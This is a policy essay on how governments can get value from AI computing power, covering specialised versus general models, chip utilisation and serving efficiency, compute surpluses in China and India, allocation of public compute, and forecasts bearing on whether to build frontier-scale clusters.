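The $9,000 training run depends on decades of public spending. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining historical observations with its physics-based model, and AIFS still needs that model every day. *AIFS* (Lang and colleagues, 2024) explains that data-driven forecasts currently take their starting conditions from conventional weather prediction systems, which turn scattered observations into a full picture of the atmosphere. A country that wanted to be self-sufficient in AI forecasting would need the satellites, weather stations and supercomputer as well as the 64 chips. Most countries can avoid this because ECMWF publishes the model and its forecasts.

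AIFS's dependence on the physics-based model also causes faults. When ECMWF updated that model in 2025, the starting values for soil moisture changed, and AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026), a presentation to other modellers, called the problem "Rain Pox". ECMWF put a corrected version into service in August 2025. Before the 2026 update, tests showed that the new starting data would raise the old AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%, so Clare and colleagues fine-tuned the new version on data from the updated system. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. A weather service that bought the chips and the model but kept no specialists would have had worse forecasts after each update, possibly without knowing why.

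Other systems need different support, including legally usable data and expert labour. Mammography software learns from images whose outcomes doctors have confirmed, and a hospital can share those only if the law and its patients allow it. Apertus appealed to officials in Ticino partly because its developers had the right to use its training data. The canton had previously used Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, which publishes the model's weights but not its full training data. Experts are also needed after training. In its guidance for public bodies, the Canton of Zurich's *Machine Translation* states that legally binding texts, such as court documents, will still need professional review.

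### Whether general models overtake specialised ones

The main objection to specialised systems is that they may be obsolete soon after they are ready. The standard example is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that the data company Bloomberg described in March 2023. Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens, using roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. About half of the tokens were financial text, much of it from the company's own archives. BloombergGPT beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

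OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a hundred times as much as BloombergGPT. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored 76% and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial agreements. Bloomberg's private data did not make up for the difference in computing power on tasks that needed reasoning.

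The comparison is weaker evidence against a project like Ticino's. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, so most of its investment went into something it could not easily update. Ticino pays only for the last stage of training. It has already switched its base model from Mixtral to Apertus and could switch again.

Protein design is now a more demanding test, because specialised models had a long lead there. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented evidence that general models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the main experiment GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human target proteins. A partner laboratory made 322 of them and found that 35, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, adds that 18 of the 35 successes involved one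 target, and another target had only one.

Specialised models did a good part of that work. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but SolubleMPNN chose the amino-acid sequences, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 selected which designs were worth making. The hit rate therefore reflects all four models together. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares that rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The targets and tests differed, so the two percentages cannot reliably rank the systems.

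Computer benchmarks compare the two kinds of model more directly, with mixed results:

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a given feature | 43.7% (OpenAI's newest internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (OpenAI's best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

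On the first task, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI also warns that the models may have memorised some of the answers, because the test structures were public. Even so, a general model has overtaken specialised ones at some tasks in a difficult field, though it remains far behind in structure prediction, which AlphaFold made famous. *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками*, a Russian magazine article by Губайловский, reports that new versions of Anthropic's Claude, another general model, predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialised networks.

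General models may replace the experts who operate specialised tools before they replace the tools themselves. In the Anthropic study *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models received a 16,000-word guide to protein design and an account for renting GPUs. The models researched each target, installed open-source design programs and chose 30 designs per target, without human help on any scientific decision. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound to their target, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets.

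The GPU budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for a batch of 14. Every model was open-source except Claude, the general model that ran the work. A public laboratory could afford such a campaign without a national cluster, although it would depend on an American company for Claude. For now, cheap specialised models are more useful with a good general model.

### The case for small language models

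An AI agent completes a task by making many separate requests to a language model, and most developers send all of them to one large general model. Many of these requests are simple and repetitive, such as extracting a date, choosing a tool or filling in a form. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Nvidia, argue that a small model can handle most of them. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

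Belcak and colleagues cite evidence that newer small models match much larger older ones on the skills AI agents need. A developer can also fine-tune a small model overnight, for example to always answer in one format. Small models cost less to run, too. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth of the computation per token that a 70-billion-parameter model does. Belcak and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 10 to 30 compared with models of 70 to 175 billion parameters.

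Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The developer records the agent's requests, removes sensitive data, groups the requests by type, fine-tunes a small model for each common type, and repeats the process as new data come in. For three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70% of the requests. These estimates are judgements about how the agents work, as they did not build the replacements.

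Their own paper raises two counterarguments. A larger model may understand language better even in narrow tasks, because it draws on more general knowledge. And a company that serves millions of customers can keep its chips busy, while a small user's chips often sit idle. The second point matters a lot to governments, because one H100 at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year whether or not anyone uses it. That would be $175 per user with 100 users, as in Ticino's trial, or $3.50 with 5,000.

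Later work has mostly narrowed the thesis. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey sympathetic to it, recommends small models as the default and large ones for difficult cases, including long chains of reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety. This still requires access to a large model and a reliable way to recognise difficult cases, because a request will not reach the large model if the small model's failure goes undetected.

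OpenAI's specialised models offer mixed evidence that specialisation reduces the need for computing power. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences developed GPT-4b micro, a small model, by further training a scaled-down general model on protein data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that in laboratory tests, proteins the model redesigned produced over 50 times as much of the markers of cell rejuvenation as the natural versions did. But the developers also found that larger models trained on more protein data did predictably better, so size still mattered. OpenAI's later life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, builds on its full-size general models. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, it beat the general GPT-5.4 on only six of eleven tasks in a biology benchmark.

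Falling prices weaken the cost argument for small specialised models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a 20-fold saving from using a small model would disappear in 16 to 22 months unless the small model improves too. Its owner can replace it with a better one, but has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing each time.

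### Where a specialised system keeps its lead

Specialised systems keep their advantage over general models longest in tasks that depend on physical measurements. A general model cannot work out today's air pressure over the Atlantic by reasoning alone, and a weather service that has the observations can also check its forecasts against them every day. Specialised systems also have an advantage in tasks that must be done quickly and often. One can produce a ten-day global forecast in minutes on a single chip, which leaves a general model little room to be cheaper, and the saving recurs with every forecast.

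Private data help less reliably, and matter when they contain information that public text lacks, such as confirmed diagnoses attached to scans. Bloomberg trained a model on its private archive, but much of what the model learned about financial language was available elsewhere. An owner can also often supply private documents to a general model when using it, without any further training.

Confidentiality is a reason to run a model locally, but not to specialise it. Ticino could have put an unmodified open-weight model in the same data centre and kept its documents just as safe. Without fine-tuning, the score on Artificialy's benchmark would have been four points lower with Apertus 8B and two points lower with the 70-billion-parameter version, which needs more hardware. If the next open-weight model scores 95% without fine-tuning, the canton will no longer need the specialised model, though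 it will still need the chips to run a model locally.

Specialised systems are most likely to lose their lead where the work consists of ordinary text, requests vary widely and answers depend on reasoning or broad knowledge. The lead is also at risk where there are too few requests to keep a chip busy, or where nobody is responsible for retraining. In those cases a government does better to spend its money on test examples whose answers its own experts have checked. Ticino, for instance, can use its human translations to test any future model, and to fine-tune it if it falls short.

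## How to get more work from chips a country already has

An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so a government can get more for its money by keeping the chips it already owns busier.

Chip utilisation can refer to three different figures. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, who wants operators to track all three. The first is the share of chips that are installed and switched on. The second is the share of those chips that have a customer or a job. The third is how much productive work the assigned chips do, which engineers usually measure as the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic that they perform. Multiplying the three gives the overall rate. If 90% of a country's chips are on, 70% of those have jobs, and the jobs use 35% of the available arithmetic, the country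 gets 22% of the computing power it paid for.

A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows what it measures. Using 35% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity is respectable in a large training run, but having jobs on only 35% of chips is poor. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip runs any program at all, so a chip can show 100% while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it could.

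### Where the capacity goes

Chips often sit unused until buildings, power or software are ready. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported in June 2025 that suppliers to India's national computing pool had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip that sits unused for its first six months loses about 15% of its value.

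Working chips sit idle for many hours because of how users book them. Researchers reserve enough chips for their busiest week and leave them idle while they fix their code. Public services need far more capacity on a weekday morning than at night, and Zheng complains that Chinese providers have no time-of-day pricing to even out demand.

Chips also do less arithmetic than they could because they spend time waiting. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must exchange results at every step, so a slow network delays them all. Chips also wait for data from their own memory, and hardware failures interrupt the work. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its largest training run, on up to 16,000 H100s, achieved 38–43% of the chips' maximum speed and suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Less expert users do worse. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant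 GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2019) found that chips with jobs in a shared Microsoft cluster were busy only about 52% of the time, even though it counted a chip as busy whenever it was doing anything at all.

### Sharing chips

The cheapest remedy is to put separate clusters behind one queue. In the simplest model, where jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait for a single machine is:

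average wait = average job length × u ÷ (1 − u)

If a single machine is busy 70% of the time, the average wait is 2.3 job lengths. At 90% it is nine, which is why no operator should aim for 100%. But if ten such machines share one queue, each can be busy 90% of the time while the average wait drops to about two-thirds of a job length, because each job takes whichever machine comes free first. A government that buys every ministry its own cluster gives up this benefit.

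The operator can then fill the remaining gaps with work that has no deadline, such as training experiments. Users have to save their progress regularly so that urgent jobs can interrupt theirs. The operator can also take back reserved chips that nobody has used for an hour or two.

Running many little-used models wastes chips, because each model normally occupies its own. Xiang, Li, Qian and colleagues found in *Aegaeon* (2025) that nearly 18% of the chips in Alibaba's online model marketplace served models that received about 1% of requests. They built a system that lets one chip switch between several models, even partway through an answer. In a trial with dozens of models, it cut the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213. Switching doesn't change the answers, but it can add delay. A government with dozens of small AI services has much the same problem.

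### More answers from each chip

To produce one token, a chip has to read all the weights it uses from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model like Ticino's takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read those weights about 210 times a second. With one user, it produces at most about 210 tokens a second and uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

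Batching means running several users' requests together, so that each reading of the model's weights serves all of them. With 64 requests at once, the limit rises to about 13,000 tokens a second, which uses about 20% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Batching does not reduce the quality of answers, but each user may wait a little longer, and it needs enough users sending requests at the same time.

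The chip must also store working notes on every conversation in progress, which limits the size of a batch. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier systems used only 20–38% of the space they set aside for these notes. Better memory management let the same chips handle two to four times as many requests at the same speed.

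Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16, so the software usually divides the weights into groups and scales each group separately. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, which takes two H100s. At four bits it needs 35 gigabytes and fits on one. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques, Pandit and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, another lost 1–3%, and 4-bit weights performed about as well as the second 8-bit format.

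Those averages may be too optimistic for a government that works in a language other than English. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a 1.7% drop on automatic tests in Japanese corresponded to a 16% drop when people judged answers to realistic requests. A ministry should have native speakers check a quantised model's answers before relying on its benchmark scores.

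Distillation trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes an example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with its reasoning model R1, and tested them on mathematics problems:

| Model | MATH-500 (easier) | AIME 2024 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 97.3% | 79.8% |
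| Distilled model, 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Distilled model, 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% |

The smallest model in the table has about a hundredth of R1's parameters. It scored less than five points below R1 on the easier test but 24 points below on the harder one, so a ministry that tests only routine requests could miss most of the drop in performance. Distillation also requires a large model to learn from, and the owners of closed models generally forbid using theirs for this.

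Routing uses a small model for easy requests and sends only the difficult ones to a large model. If an 8-billion-parameter model handles 60% of requests at a ninth of the computation, and a 70-billion-parameter model handles the rest, the total falls to 47% of what the large model alone would need. Even if the small model needed no computation, the total would still be 40%. The routers trained in *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by 85% on a test of conversation, but by only 35% on school mathematics, where fewer questions were easy enough for the small model.

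These gains overlap. A distilled model already fits on one chip, for example, so quantising it saves less hardware.

### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a government owns 10,000 chips that run useful jobs 30% of the time, so they do as much work as 3,000 chips running constantly. If better scheduling raises the share to 70%, they do the work of 7,000. Doing that much work at the old rate would take about 23,300 chips (7,000 ÷ 0.3), so the improvement is equivalent to adding about 13,300 chips. Those would cost $400 million to $670 million at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices for H100-class chips, and they would need 17 to 24 megawatts of power.

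The 70% here is the share of time the chips are in use. Expecting a large training run to reach 70% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate would be unrealistic, since Meta reached 43% at best.

The gain is large for a country that wants to run public services, but it does little for one that wants to train frontier models. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, 110 times that of a cluster of 10,000. Raising utilisation from 30% to 70% multiplies the smaller cluster's output by 2.3 and leaves a 47-fold gap, if SpaceXAI makes no improvements of its own. Even at 100%, the gap would be 33-fold. The largest site's computing power has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would cancel the improvement in less than nine months. Quantisation and batching cannot close the gap either, because the leading companies use them too.

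### China's idle data centres

China built data centres on a large scale before it had users for them. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that many new Chinese data centres were empty. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises the investigation, including an estimate from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. According to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, developers had announced more than 500 projects and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. In a July 2025 Reuters story carried by Malay Mail, four people said utilisation was around 20–30%. Neither estimate comes with a definition, so they could refer to chips without customers, chips that customers had booked but weren't using, or both.

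Local governments and investors had expected the state and its companies to buy the computing time. Many built data centres in the west, where power is cheap. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts solar power there at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. But the western sites lacked fibre-optic cables, skilled staff and nearby customers, and answers took too long to reach users in the east. Mixed hardware also made the spare capacity hard to pool, because software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's.

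China's central government responded by restricting construction and planning to sell the surplus computing power. Malay Mail reports that planners began requiring a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use for new projects, and barred local governments from small ones. Cancellations rose from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 over the following 18 months. The state also began connecting data centres through a national platform. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (China Economic Net, 2026) reports that the platform now monitors capacity nationwide and lists over 2,000 computing products, but the number of listings does not show how much computing power has been sold.

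Construction continued anyway. China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026 (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second), up 177% in a year, according to official figures in China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that growing use of language models and agents had by then caused shortages of advanced capacity, while some of the older and weaker stock remained underused. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, also find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute both to the industry building data centres for many small customers before AI companies needed large data centres.

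Demand did arrive, which partly supports building ahead of it. But some chips, and some sites that local governments had chosen, still went unused, and hardware that sat idle for eighteen months had lost much of its value by the time customers came.

### Unused subsidies in India

India has a similar mismatch on a smaller scale. Its government pays private suppliers to provide chips, which approved projects can use at a discount. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a pool of 38,231 chips at an average of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. In October 2026 a senior official nevertheless told Business Standard there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

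Government figures suggest the same. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. The whole pool could supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out the developers of India's subsidised foundation models, who are probably the heaviest users, so actual use could be much higher.

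Two weeks after the official's remark, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian companies were waiting three to four months for chips. The payments company Juspay said it would buy more if it could get them. Both accounts can be true, because the pool rents out hours in a data centre and these buyers want something else. Juspay runs models on machines it controls, and a robotics company needs physical processor cards. Many young start-ups also have free credits from commercial cloud companies, so a public discount matters less to them.

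The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the next round, which covers 10,000 chips, it will also buy five years of computing time and hand it out as applicants come forward. Buying the time protects the suppliers but makes the treasury pay for idle chips. The official gave 57 and 168 rupees an hour as examples of winning bids. At those prices, five years of all 10,000 chips would cost 25 billion to 74 billion rupees, out of the mission's total budget of about 104 billion. By the fifth year, the chips would have lost most of their value.

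### Who gets public computing time

Public research systems usually have the opposite problem, too little computing power. The US National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers time on government supercomputers and donated commercial clouds. Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that it offers 3.77 exaFLOPS, roughly 5,000 H100s, and consider this too little for the country's researchers. They infer the shortage from the size of the system and do not count rejected applications. Whether it is too little also depends on the work. At 35% of peak speed, the pilot would need more than two years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could complete about fifteen runs the size of AlphaFold's every day.

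In Europe, the EuroHPC programme shares supercomputers across countries and charges researchers nothing. Free computing time will attract a queue almost regardless of how much is available, so a long queue is weaker evidence of a shortage than India's unclaimed discount is that the computing on offer didn't suit users.

Eligibility rules can also hide demand. *Can Canada Compute?* (Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, 2024) found that government and universities held about 91% of the capacity of Canada's large computing sites, while most AI companies bought time from American cloud providers. The queue for public machines would not have included those companies' demand.

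*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts public computing programmes by who supplies the machines. Some states run general-purpose supercomputers, while others build systems specifically for AI, support networks of smaller centres, or pay for time on commercial clouds. The survey draws on more than 20 interviews and two roundtables, so it compares the programmes' designs rather than their measured results. A state that owns its machines must still decide who may use them, a choice the survey leaves open.

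Peer review suits large scientific projects. Applicants explain how they would use the computing time, and experts choose among the proposals. EuroHPC also admits companies if they publish their results, so the public benefits. But review takes time, and a start-up with a product to finish may be unable to wait for a decision or publish its results.

Vouchers are faster. The state gives users credit to spend with a commercial provider, and pays only for computing time that someone wants. Davies and Vipra think vouchers help small companies and researchers but may simply subsidise the dominant cloud firms, and vouchers do nothing to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. They also don't create chips, so in a shortage they may mainly raise prices. In China, according to The Strategist, Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered more generous vouchers than some western cities, which drew customers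 away from the places with idle machines.

In a mission-based call, the government names a problem and invites proposals. India chose 20 foundation-model projects this way, eight of them small language models. This method suits a state that already knows which uses it wants. It can still leave chips idle if few capable teams apply, or if the winners lack data or engineers. Davies and Vipra therefore want governments to provide data and engineers along with the computing time. They also recommend considering conditions on access so that public money brings public benefits.

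A single cluster can combine these methods. The operator could reserve some capacity for government services, award larger blocks by peer review, and sell the rest by the hour to users who accept that their jobs may be interrupted. Awards should lapse if their holders do not use them, since an approved project keeps others off the chips even when it has no jobs running.

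## The argument for building as much computing power as possible

Better scheduling will not get a state to the frontier, so a state that wants to train frontier models needs a reason to buy far more chips. The full argument has five premises:

1. General AI may arrive within the planning period, and would be worth far more than today's uses of AI.
2. Compute is the input that most limits progress towards it.
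3. This particular state can reach the frontier if it has enough compute.
4. Owning a frontier model brings a state more than buying access to one.
5. The computing capacity keeps much of its value if general AI does not come.

The first four have to be true together. The last limits the loss if one of them turns out to be false.

### Who has argued for it

The best-known early version is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, expected trillion-dollar training clusters by about 2030, and predicted that the US government would take a leading role in developing AGI. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before China.

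The most prominent calls of 2026 for more computing power come from Europe. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to hold 15% of global AI computing capacity by 2030. The European Union now has less than 5%. Even if world capacity only doubled each year from 2026 to 2030, the EU would need about 48 times its current capacity to triple its share. The group's document, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), had no company or government funding. It does not cover how to support the adoption of AI, so it does not compare computing power with the main alternative use of the money.

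*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026, follows a civil servant who fails to persuade her superiors to invest faster while Europe declines. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron accepts several of the scenario's recommendations but rejects heavy investment in extra compute. The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the scenario's premise that frontier models are the core of all value. According to her *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the scenario would have Europe offer American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to build there, and ask for access to models in return. This plan involves a large amount of compute but does not require Europe to train a frontier model.

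### Whether general AI comes in time

The case for an early arrival became much stronger in 2026. In September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, where the smooth solution breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model unavailable to the public, and that a computer formally verified it. The work took 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The News International's *OpenAI claims breakthrough on century-old Navier-Stokes maths problem* (2026).

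Few people expected this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected such a result in about 2054. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also expected it to score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the same date, and it had reached 53% a year before then.

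Mathematics and programming may be unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check the answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addresses this objection in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), quoting the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly needs to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which it can measure. AI has also resolved hundreds of problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades, often by combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks much of AI research is similar work.

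*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) grants that current models' limited ability to learn holds back their productivity in ordinary jobs. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Forecasts made in 2026 vary enormously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the estimate of Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The AI Futures Project published its own figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The slowest forecasts, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction.

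| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | one in three within a year |
| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November | AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
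| Erdil, November | The same | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Expert panel, April–May | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk-based occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The panel's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century at all, or about 20% overall. The panel's definition is demanding, since the AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. But the panel answered before the summer's results in mathematics, and on other questions it has predicted slower progress than occurred.

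The case for new construction by a new entrant is strongest if general AI arrives in the early 2030s. At the pace of recent American projects, a state that breaks ground in 2027 would probably open a gigawatt site between 2028 and 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, somebody else's AI could be doing all white-collar work before the site opens. If Erdil's median is right, the first set of chips will have worn out or lost nearly all its value by 2040.

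The economic gain from general AI is just as uncertain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds estimates that run from almost no effect on GDP to explosive growth, largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed both groups, among others, and the median respondent in each expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Economists gave an average 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and expected growth of about 3.5% a year if it happened. By 2050 that would make the economy 25% larger than it would otherwise be, a difference of $11 trillion a year. General AI could therefore plausibly be worth far more than present uses, even by the estimates of economists who doubt that growth would explode. Most of that gain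 would come from using AI, regardless of who owned the model.

### Whether compute is what limits progress

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the usual case for building more computing power. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much training computation as GPT-2, released four years earlier, and larger models trained on more data had reliably performed better. Another 10,000-fold increase by 2030 would require the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. Belfield uses this to argue for a joint project between the United States and its allies, but concedes that the argument would weaken if better methods made scale less important.

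Methods plainly matter too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra treats an AI system's capability as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

Researchers find better methods, but they need chips to test their ideas. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, Cotra's simple model gives:

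speed of progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

Multiplying either research labour or experiment compute by nine makes methods improve three times as fast, so a state with nine times its rival's experiment compute but a ninth of the rival's research labour would only keep pace. This formula assumes that labour and compute matter equally, but under any similar formula, chips are a poor substitute for researchers once a project is short of researchers.

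Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI progress can speed up for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. In the spring of 2026 the company released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the improvement might simply reflect an exceptionally large increase in training compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

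The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

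A supporter of maximising can answer that AI research assistants run on chips as well. Patel reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that is $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days. Chips are therefore starting to supply research labour, which makes computing power more important. But the most useful labour comes from a developer's best unreleased model, so the leading developers gain most from each extra chip.

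Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether this process can keep accelerating without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably improve its own methods fast enough to make years of progress in months, which Erdil doubts. Each view supports one of the first two premises and weakens the other. If Kokotajlo is right, general AI will come soon, but the last advances will come mainly from better methods, so a newcomer's extra chips will matter less. If Erdil is right, chips will remain a tight limit and general AI will probably come later.

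### The record of catching up

Anton Leicht names xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, as the exception to the rule that late entrants fail. The company installed about 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time. Enough chips can therefore bring a new company near the frontier within two years. But Musk also had one of the world's largest fortunes, experienced researchers from other laboratories, and a site in the United States, where Nvidia could deliver chips without an export licence.

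Even so, the company, now called SpaceXAI, has not left its rivals behind, and one of them, Anthropic, now uses its Memphis sites.

Other newcomers have done worse. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, partly for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, and within a year Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff. The best state-backed comparison is Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. It was the largest open-weight model at the time but did not match GPT-4, and the institute's later models were much smaller.

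Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, came closer to the frontier with no more computation than Falcon used, while American export controls restricted the chips they could buy:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
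| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | over 10²⁶ |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

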